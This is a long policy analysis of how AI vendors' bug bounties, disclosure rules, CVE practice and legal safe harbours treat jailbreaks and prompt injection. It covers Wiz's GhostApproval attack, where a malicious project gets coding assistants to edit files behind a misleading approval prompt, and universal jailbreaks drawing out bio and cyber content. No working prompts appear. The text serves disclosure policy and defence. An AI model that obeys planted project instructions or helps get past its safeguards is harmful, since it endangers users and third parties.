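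Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* support this position with an older distinction between security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, and abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". The vendor should often keep such a feature and add protections against people exploiting it at scale. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that helps Google's case, noting that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting an abusive letter. But a spell-checker tells the writer nothing new, whereas a jailbroken model may supply the instructions that a would-be attacker lacks.

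That difference is also the problem with Google's first reason. It works well for a user who coaxes a rude joke out of a chatbot, but in Barton-Cooper's case, the people at risk from a chemical weapon would not have been in the session. The other two reasons are stronger, but they are mostly reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, and a vendor can treat a jailbreak as a flaw without paying for it. A vendor can also ask for only certain kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and Anthropic takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model through HackerOne. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, but far fewer work across a whole dangerous subject. On mitigation, Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that some defences stop a whole class of jailbreaks at once.

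Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounties, though Brown and Jaycox accepted that they have "real, negative effects". They reported that researchers kept asking for a wider scope, and planned grants for selected people to study jailbreaks. In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws, which again excluded jailbreaks, along with prompt injection and alignment issues. Google still encouraged researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

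Other vendors exclude AI flaws on similar grounds. Piao and colleagues counted eight that cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven that called the behaviour expected, and five, including Meta, that objected to results nobody could reproduce consistently. OpenAI argued that such issues "cannot be fixed directly". Inconsistent results and the lack of a direct fix are real difficulties for a vendor's engineers, but they are poor measures of how dangerous a flaw is, since an attacker needs only one success and benefits if the vendor has no fix.

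### The rules at the largest vendors

| Vendor | A chatbot that gives forbidden answers | An assistant that an outsider hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public bounty; occasional private campaigns cover particular harms | In scope if the attack works at least half the time |
| Anthropic | Outside the main bounty; separate programmes and mailboxes take reports | The main bounty takes flaws in code and infrastructure, including ways around Claude Code's permission prompt |
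| Microsoft | Some categories in scope for investigation, with no severity rating and no Copilot bounty | Critical if an attacker can steal data without a click from the victim; important if the attack needs one or more |
| Google | Outside the AI bounty, though Google encourages reports | Prompt injection as such is outside the AI bounty |

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The 50 per cent threshold makes reports easier for its staff to reproduce, but it also excludes serious attacks. A hijack that succeeds one time in five would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to a thousand people could expect to take over 200 assistants. Jailbreaks remain outside this programme. Someone who found a similar method to Barton-Cooper's for an OpenAI model would need one of the private campaigns to cover it,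 or would have to ask OpenAI for an exception on the grounds that the flaw has a direct path to harm and a clear remedy.

Microsoft goes further in grading AI flaws. Its classification applies the outcome-oriented view by rating prompt injection according to what the attacker gains. For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. One category of such content is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays nothing for content issues, but finders can submit them through the same portal by selecting "AI derived harm". The program also excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker, and it refers finders to OpenAI if the fault lies in an OpenAI model.

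Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and give an address for reporting them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address. Anthropic also has a form for biological threats and a HackerOne programme for Fable 5, so a finder has at least four places to send a jailbreak of a Claude model. To join the paid programme for model safety, a finder must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Most vendors still offer less than this, and xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

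Finders also have to work out which company is responsible. Many applications run on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues point out that the finder may not know which company that is. They want application vendors either to forward the finder's report to the model's maker or to name the AI services they depend on.

### Six rulings on one kind of flaw

Vendors rarely judge the same flaw at the same time, but between February and March 2026 the cloud security company Wiz reported one pattern of flaw to six of them. It affected their AI coding assistants, programs that read and edit a developer's files. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes how a malicious project could lead an assistant to alter sensitive files elsewhere on the developer's computer, and in the worst case let an attacker take over the machine. Some assistants showed an approval prompt first, but it named a harmless project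 file. Amazon's and Windsurf's assistants made the change before the user could approve it, and Augment's showed no prompt at all.

| Product | Vendor's answer by 8 July 2026 | Time from report to answer | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed | 83 days | Yes |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed | 85 days | Under assessment |
| Cursor | Fixed | 98 days | Yes |
| Augment | Acknowledged, with no further update | 12 days | No |
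| Windsurf | Acknowledged, with no further update | 113 days | No |
| Claude Code | Rejected | 1 day | No |

Anthropic rejected the report because the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. Before a session starts, Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust the working folder. In Wiz's test, the user had confirmed this and then approved the edit. On this view, the user is responsible for both decisions.

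Wiz replied that informed consent requires accurate information. In its tests, Claude Code's written reasoning identified the real target, but the approval request showed only the harmless name. Wiz's argument seems stronger than Anthropic's. Asking about each edit is useful only if trusting a folder doesn't already count as consent to the edit, and users can't judge an edit when the request names the wrong file. Anthropic's position would be more persuasive if the prompt had shown the real destination and the user had approved the edit anyway.

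Wiz also noticed that later versions of Claude Code warned users about such edits. Anthropic at first declined to comment on whether Wiz's report had prompted the change. On 7 July, the day before publication, it told Wiz that this refusal had been an automatic reply and that the warning dated from version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before the report. Wiz's summary lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, apparently the one it tested, and neither company explains why the warning would not have appeared in that version. By its own account, Anthropic added the warning as "proactive security hardening", although it held that the behaviour the warning guarded against was not a vulnerability.

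Wiz also wrote that the majority of the vendors had treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it, but in its own table only three of the six had done so. One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions. Google's ownership does not undermine the technical finding, since Wiz rated Google's version of the flaw critical too, but it is a reason to treat the comparison of vendors' conduct with some care.

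The written policies were a poor guide to these outcomes. Anthropic closed the report within a day, although its policy is one of the nine most welcoming in the study of 264 vendors. Cursor's policy does not mention AI flaws, but the company issued a fix and a CVE number. These cases show that a finder cannot tell from a policy how the vendor is likely to rule, though six products are far too few to show that policies never matter.

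### What reaches the public record

On the day Wiz published its findings, the CVE catalogue listed GhostApproval in two of six products. The public knows of the dispute over Claude Code because Wiz wrote about it. Counting CVE numbers can therefore understate how widespread a flaw is. The shortfall depends partly on vendors, because under the CVE programme a company can become the authority that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products.

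OpenAI is one such authority. Its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025) restricts CVE numbers to exploitable and important security flaws that outsiders report. OpenAI generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers, and the policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, hallucinations or ways around its content rules. A jailbreak of ChatGPT would therefore be excluded both because it concerns the model's behaviour and because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. A practical argument for leaving out server-side flaws is that people use CVE numbers to learn which software they need to update, and ChatGPT's users have nothing to update. But a CVE number also creates a lasting public record, and nothing replaces that record when the vendor decides not to assign a number.

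A finder who disagrees with a vendor's decision can take the dispute up the CVE programme's hierarchy to MITRE. OpenAI's policy gives an address for questions about numbering but does not mention this route. An appeal might help in a case like Claude Code's, where the two sides disagree about whether a recognised type of software weakness counts as a vulnerability. It is unlikely to help with a jailbreak, because getting a model to explain how to make a weapon may not meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

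The public learns even less from bounty payments. In the first year of Google's rewards for generative AI, researchers submitted more than 140 reports, and about one in six, or roughly 23, led to a product change. Brown and Jaycox give the totals, including more than $50,000 in rewards, but do not list the flaws. SecurityWeek reported that total rewards for AI products had passed $430,000 by October 2025. These sums show that Google accepted a good many findings, but outsiders cannot learn from them what was wrong, which products were affected or how long the flaws lasted. Ten vendors in the sample of Piao and colleagues ran private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see.

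The finder can fill the gap by publishing, as Wiz did, and vendors differ in how much they restrict this. Google requires time to fix a flaw before it will pay, but Brown and Jaycox summarise its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence", and Google comments on draft disclosures when researchers share them. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw secret while it works on a fix, then agrees a timetable with them. Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish in its bounty rules, but asks the finder not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written confirmation. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation.

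Vendors do not always act on the reports they receive. Piao and colleagues cite Boucher and co-authors, who told the makers of several commercial language systems about a shared weakness and received little response. Most of the companies did not fix it at the time, and the public record of the weakness is an academic paper.

### The finder's legal position

Testing an AI system can break the vendor's terms of service, computer misuse law and copyright law. Terms of service are the most immediate concern for someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, because the vendor can close the account without going to court. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox say the exception also lets security researchers report flaws through a product's feedback button.

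In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises access to a computer without authorisation. Courts have yet to settle what counts as authorisation when an AI agent logs in for someone. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, a federal appeals court has to consider a customer who gives an agent their Amazon password although Amazon forbids it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that the agent stands in the customer's place and so has authorisation, but accepts that precedent does not cleanly resolve the case. The July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, notes that the ruling will affect researchers who use AI agents in their testing, and the safe harbours that protect them.

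Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Good-faith security research on computer programs is exempt, but supporters must ask the Copyright Office to renew the exemption every three years. According to the September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, four petitioners had done so by early that month and nobody had filed an objection. The bulletin expected a simple renewal. Because the exemption is for "security research", it fits someone who extracts a model from a locked device better than someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse.

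Vendors can reduce the legal risk to researchers by offering a safe harbour. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and 33 co-authors call for AI vendors to run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour for researchers who follow published rules of engagement. The safe harbour needs to be equally broad, because one limited to website bugs does not protect a person who reports a jailbreak.

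Many vendors now have some form of safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The protection depends heavily on the wording. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Its 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of its models from the vulnerabilities it covers, and its 2026 bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, so a person who jailbreaks Claude and writes to the address Anthropic provides for reporting jailbreaks cannot be sure that the promise applies. The promise also doesn't mention account bans. An earlier, unpaid disclosure programme at Anthropic carried HackerOne's standard safe harbour, called the Gold Standard, but the company moved that programme into the bounty in May 2026.

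OpenAI's bounty terms in July 2024 came closer to what Longpre and co-authors want. OpenAI did not accept or pay for reports of model issues through that bounty, but it expressly extended its safe harbour to research on them. A vendor that finds jailbreaks too numerous to reward can still promise not to sue the people who report them.

No vendor can promise that the state will not prosecute. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, and 80 per cent of security professionals in a 2020 CyberUp Campaign survey feared prosecution for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities and meet certain safeguards, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). There was a proposal by May 2026,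 but Jen Ellis, a government adviser, told The Record that it was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Critics say that it would cover only a small part of professional testing and would exclude bug-bounty hunting and writing proofs that a flaw can be exploited, which are two of the things a finder is most likely to do.

A second route was open in the House of Lords, where members of several parties had proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The committee had not reached it by 3 September, with one sitting left. The amendment would give the government 12 months to report on whether researchers need a defence, but would not create one.

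## How AI bug bounties work and what their results show

A bounty for ordinary software pays for any qualifying flaw that people report. OpenAI and Anthropic also run bounties for dangerous jailbreaks, but in these the vendor chooses the participants, sets the questions and judges the answers. Someone who already has a jailbreak, as Barton-Cooper did, may not get in.

### One jailbreak's route through a bounty

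OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5.5 bounty from 23 April to 22 June, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). It wanted people with experience in security, biosafety or AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. It also invited testers from a list it had already vetted.

A biologist whose application was accepted then signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" (a completion is the model's answer). So before starting the work or knowing whether it would pay anything, the biologist had given up the right to discuss it.

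The task was to write one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions. The prompt had to work in a new, empty chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. It also had to work in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding assistant, so a prompt that worked only on the ChatGPT website did not qualify.

OpenAI requires a single prompt that works on every question because it wants universal jailbreaks, and a trick that depends on the wording of one question will fail on the others. It set ten questions in its 2025 bounties for ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, 2025) and GPT-5, but five in 2026. If a prompt works on any given question four times in five, and the results are independent, it gets through ten questions about 11 per cent of the time and five about 33 per cent. The 2026 test was therefore easier to pass, unless its questions were harder. Both 2025 bounties also offered $10,000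 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several different jailbreaks. In 2026 an attempt that fell just short could earn only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI decides whether the answers count, and entrants do not see the marking guide. The $25,000 prize was only for the first universal jailbreak that passed. Any later one, even if it used an entirely different method, could earn at most a discretionary award. This is a weakness in the design, because a model may have dozens of universal jailbreaks and the first win removes most of the incentive to look for the rest. Anthropic's bounty pays for each new universal jailbreak.

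OpenAI's published terms set no deadline for a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that the companies listen even to FAR.AI without guaranteeing that they will act on a finding, and that they set their own timetables for changing safeguards.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 counted. OpenAI announced no winners with the change. The higher reward may mean that nobody had passed the test, or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted more such findings, but outsiders cannot tell which.

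### From short tests to standing programmes

Anthropic began running invitation-only bounties in 2024 as an occasional test of safeguards under development. That year it took applications until 16 August from people with a record of finding jailbreaks, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

The 2025 round tested an updated version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters built around a written list of the content a model may and may not produce. Participants received early access to the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that drew out information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The round lasted about a week, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism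 Forum. At the same time, Anthropic opened a form where anyone could submit a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak had to get the model to answer a biological weapons question given on the form. Anthropic promised to reply to successful entrants within seven days but did not promise to pay them.

The current version of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has no closing date. It pays up to $35,000, with larger rewards for getting more detailed and accurate answers from the model, and gives participants free access to a model with the latest safeguards. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so an entrant who gets past the filters may still show that monitoring would have caught a real attacker.

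Anthropic's open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks resulted from a dispute with the US government. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model, apparently because officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone to comply. When the controls ended in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Quartz (2026) reported the programme along with plans for a shared severity scale and earlier government access to future models.

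The table gives the terms as of mid-2026, except for Google's, which are from October 2025. For the Safety Bug Bounty, it uses OpenAI's general disclosure rule.

| | OpenAI biology bounty | Anthropic biology bounty | Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Google AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Vetted applicants and invited testers | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
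| Scope | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account controls | Altered accounts, leaked data, stolen models |
| Top payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None | $7,500 | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Confidentiality | NDA on all work | NDA, even on fixed jailbreaks | No NDA | Secret until a fix | Google needs time to fix the flaw |
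| Right to publish | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent | Yes, at an agreed time | Yes, on an agreed timetable | Yes, after time for a fix |
| Published results | None with the July terms | None with the terms | None at launch | Six rewards by spring 2026 | More than $430,000 by October 2025 |

The highest payments come with the strictest confidentiality terms. Someone who finds a biology jailbreak can seek up to $50,000 but must give up the right to discuss it. Reporting a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 carries no such restriction, but it is unpaid. Neither company's terms offer both payment for a universal jailbreak and the right to publish it.

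### What the companies have paid for

OpenAI's older security bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws, rewarded 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, or about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. When *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, the Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six, and its average payment over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum.

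According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Two less flattering explanations are that few people knew of the programme and that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or why. The essay's count of six rewards starts in July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce the programme to the public until March 2026, so the total may reflect only a few months of wide participation.

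A single live hacking event seems to account for most of what Google paid for reports of AI flaws between 2023 and October 2025. Google invited researchers to Tokyo in April 2025 for an event devoted to AI, where they filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By October, Google's rewards for AI flaws since 2023 had reached only a little over $430,000, though the two totals may not count exactly the same rewards. Invited experts may search harder when the prizes are large, or they may have saved up findings for the event.

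Google's standing AI programme, which opened that October, bases rewards on the product and the harm. SecurityWeek listed up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search, and up to $15,000 for doing the same through a lesser one. A multiplier can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

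Critics object to the entry thresholds as well as the size of the rewards. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls OpenAI's 50 per cent reliability threshold for attacks that hijack agents far too demanding. However, the essay also quotes a rule under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the finder proves that the result was not a fluke.

OpenAI has a reason to want that proof, because engineers can waste days trying to reproduce a one-off answer. But a vendor that hosts its own model may be able to look up the conversation. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. Where such records exist, one success is enough to show that the flaw is real, and further trials can show how often it appears. The vendor could then base the reward on both severity and frequency.

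OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays its top reward of $7,500 only for reports of serious, consistently reproducible issues that include clear steps for fixing them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A finder can often suggest a fix for a website bug, but someone who has never seen inside the model will find it much harder to say how OpenAI should change the model's behaviour.

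Low pay also limits what anyone can learn from a bounty. Suppose the biologist has a 2 per cent chance of being first to pass OpenAI's test and expects to spend 40 hours on it (both figures are invented). A $25,000 prize is worth $500 on average, or $12.50 an hour, and the July increase raises that to $25 an hour. Many people do this work for reputation instead of money, but a non-disclosure agreement removes most of that reward. If the most capable people decide not to enter, an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the model is safe.

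### What a clean result proves

One successful attempt proves that a jailbreak exists, but failed attempts can only put an upper limit on the estimated chance of success, and that limit depends on how many attempts failed.

If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

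A one per cent success rate is high for a product that anyone can attack. A vendor could truthfully report that 300 attacks on such a model had failed, even though the chance of the next 1,000 all failing would be only about 1 in 23,000.

Attempts in a bounty are not independent, though. Suppose ten people each send 30 prompts, and each person's prompts are all variations on one idea. If all 300 attempts fail, only ten ideas have been tested. If each idea succeeds or fails as a whole, n in the formula should be ten, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small n, so this figure comes from the full equation.) The ten people may also have read the same public posts about jailbreaking, in which case even their ideas overlap.

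Testers also learn from each refusal and adjust the next prompt. The hundredth attempt may be much better than the first, so early failures are weak evidence of what the same person could do with another week.

The rate p also depends on the testers. It describes particular people using particular methods, so it cannot be applied to a state laboratory or a hobbyist with an unusual idea. In one case, government testers with deeper access to Anthropic's systems found a universal jailbreak that evaded standard detection. According to CyberScoop, the flaw was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it. Few criminals have that kind of access, so they might not have found the flaw themselves. But outsiders who learn of a jailbreak can use it without the access needed to find it.

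A bounty result also applies only to the subject its questions cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, help with cyberattacks. If nobody had passed the biology test on GPT-5.6, that result would not have been evidence against a jailbreak for cyberattacks.

### Thousands of hours on Fable 5

Vendors often report hours of testing instead of the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers, including the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It says none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities.

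Dividing three by the number of hours of testing does not give a success rate per attempt, because the number of attempts in an hour varies. One tester may spend an hour on a single long conversation, while another runs a program that sends thousands of prompts. The same calculation can give an upper limit on the rate of discovery per hour, but only if we assume that every hour has the same chance of producing a jailbreak.

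If "thousands" means 3,000, finding nothing in that time puts the discovery rate below about one per 1,000 hours, again with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 of them each spent ten hours on an attack, they would put in 2,000 hours. At the upper limit of the rate, they would make two discoveries on average, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. The failure to find a universal jailbreak in testing is therefore compatible with one turning up within days of release or with none turning up for years, because the calculation gives only an upper limit on the rate.

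The assumption that all hours of testing count equally is also doubtful. Anthropic gave one total for all the testers, without the number of people, their methods or the hours each group contributed. A specialist's hour is worth more than a beginner's, and the first hour on a new idea is worth more than the fortieth on a failing one. If Anthropic strengthened the safeguards during those weeks, the testers spent the earlier hours on a system that it never released.

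Anthropic suspected that no vendor could achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its stated aim was to make such jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to catch their users through monitoring.

The hours spent testing are much better evidence for that claim. The AI Security Institute has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly. If mixed teams spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and found none, the effort required had probably risen much further. This deters casual misusers, but it does less to stop a well-funded group or anyone who can copy a method someone else has found.

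Vendors could make these results more informative by reporting how many testers took part, how many distinct approaches they tried, how long each tester kept going and how close the best attempt came to passing. Publishing this would carry little risk because it wouldn't reveal a working prompt.

### The British agencies' principles

In the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, Kate S of the UK's NCSC and Robert Kirk of the institute consider how such programmes should run. They call paid ones safeguard bypass bounty programmes and unpaid ones safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, their advice draws on the NCSC's research and the institute's experience of judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

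They want the scope to be clear enough that participants know what counts as success. OpenAI's test is clear, at least to entrants who have seen the questions, because a single prompt either gets all five answered or does not. Anthropic's test is vaguer because the company pays for "substantial amounts of harmful information" as judged by its own undisclosed criteria.

Developers should also review their safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before the programme opens. Otherwise they pay outsiders to report what their own staff could have found, and easy flaws take up the time of the people who handle reports. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. Such tools would have helped Barton-Cooper, who had to send xAI screenshots.

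Infosecurity Magazine also relayed the agencies' warning that sorting and managing reports can be expensive. Developers should have mature security management before they invite reports, because they might otherwise mishandle them. Having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. These warnings are a good reason not to demand that every small AI company open a bounty immediately, but they hardly excuse the largest vendors, which have run bounties for ordinary software for years.

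The agencies left several questions for further research, including what incentives participants need and how public the programmes should be, both of which are at issue in the dispute over non-disclosure agreements.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Anthropic lets participants in its biology bounty say that the programme exists and that they are taking part. They need its permission to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants, or any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers everything from the prompts to the correspondence.

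Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would "sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", possibly without being paid. Users of the forum Hacker News objected that the GPT-5.5 bounty gives no recourse to participants whose entries OpenAI rejects, and that people outside the programme have no responsible way to report. One wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest", but that the agreement was a lot to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who collected these reactions, take them as a sign that capable testers may be staying away. A few forum comments are weak evidence of that, but if only a small number of people can break the best safeguards, losing even a few of them would matter.

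The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Keeping the five questions secret also protects the test. If they leaked, entrants could build prompts that work only on those five, and the test would no longer measure universality.

The case for secrecy weakens after a fix, but more for some of the information the agreements cover than for the rest. A model's detailed answer about a biological weapon is as dangerous after the fix as before it, so keeping such answers secret permanently is reasonable. The case for keeping the prompt secret is less clear, because the prompt no longer works on the repaired model but might work on another vendor's model, or on the repaired one after some rewording. Knowing that someone got past the safeguards on a certain date helps an attacker very little, but OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid participants to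 disclose that.

Secrecy also obstructs warnings to other vendors. It is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on other vendors' models may report it to anyone but the company running the bounty. This matters because *Policy Pulse* describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The comment was about a jailbreak from the AI Security Institute that drew out forbidden cyber content on every query tested.

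Anthropic gives researchers more freedom in two other programmes. Under the rules of its public security bounty, researchers can report similar flaws to other organisations, and Anthropic promises that it "will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 also allows such reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which the agreement would still keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but the finder could describe the work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period if no fix came. The agreement would also allow reports to governments and other affected vendors. The biologist could then write that in May one prompt got GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions, and that OpenAI took, say, three weeks to stop it. Without the time limit, a vendor that alone decides when a flaw counts as fixed could postpone even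 this summary indefinitely.

A summary that names the general type of attack can help others find a variant that the fix missed. The finder can leave the type out, or wait until other vendors have tested their own models against it. If the technique is already public, naming it reveals very little.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks so much more openly than biological ones more because of government pressure over Fable 5 than because of any difference in the danger. A more charitable explanation is that software owners can patch the flaws a cyber jailbreak exposes, while nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way. That would justify tighter control of biological prompts and answers, but not forbidding a finder to say that a jailbreak existed once it has been fixed.

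## Who grades a jailbreak, and by what scale

In June 2026, US officials thought one jailbreak was serious enough to justify export controls on a commercial model, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. There was no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and Anthropic soon drafted one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to everyone, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose release overlapped with the dispute.

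| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | A US export control order bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the government has vetted |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
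| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 8 July | The White House clears a wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

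Amazon's account comes from press reports. CyberScoop writes that Amazon claimed in a threat intelligence report to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities, and that the report alarmed the Trump administration. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials soon after the discovery. The articles leave open how dangerous Amazon thought the finding was and whether it wanted the government to restrict the model.

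The government's reasoning is even harder to establish. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter cited national security without giving specifics, and by that evening Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, interprets the concern as a fear that a jailbroken frontier model could give attackers offensive abilities. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that their talks had brought "significant progress", and mentioned the company's commitment to work on standards for assessing model security.

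Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, and many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed, or whether its testers directed the models to the faulty code, which would make a flaw much easier to find.

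Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report's contents warranted (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Kahn (2026), Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she has said it was not paying her (Willison, 2026).

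Anthropic described what the technique had unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description fits the bug-finding better than the exploit code. In early July, Anthropic listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that it expects Fable 5 to block. The government therefore had some reason to think the safeguards had failed, even if the failure gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

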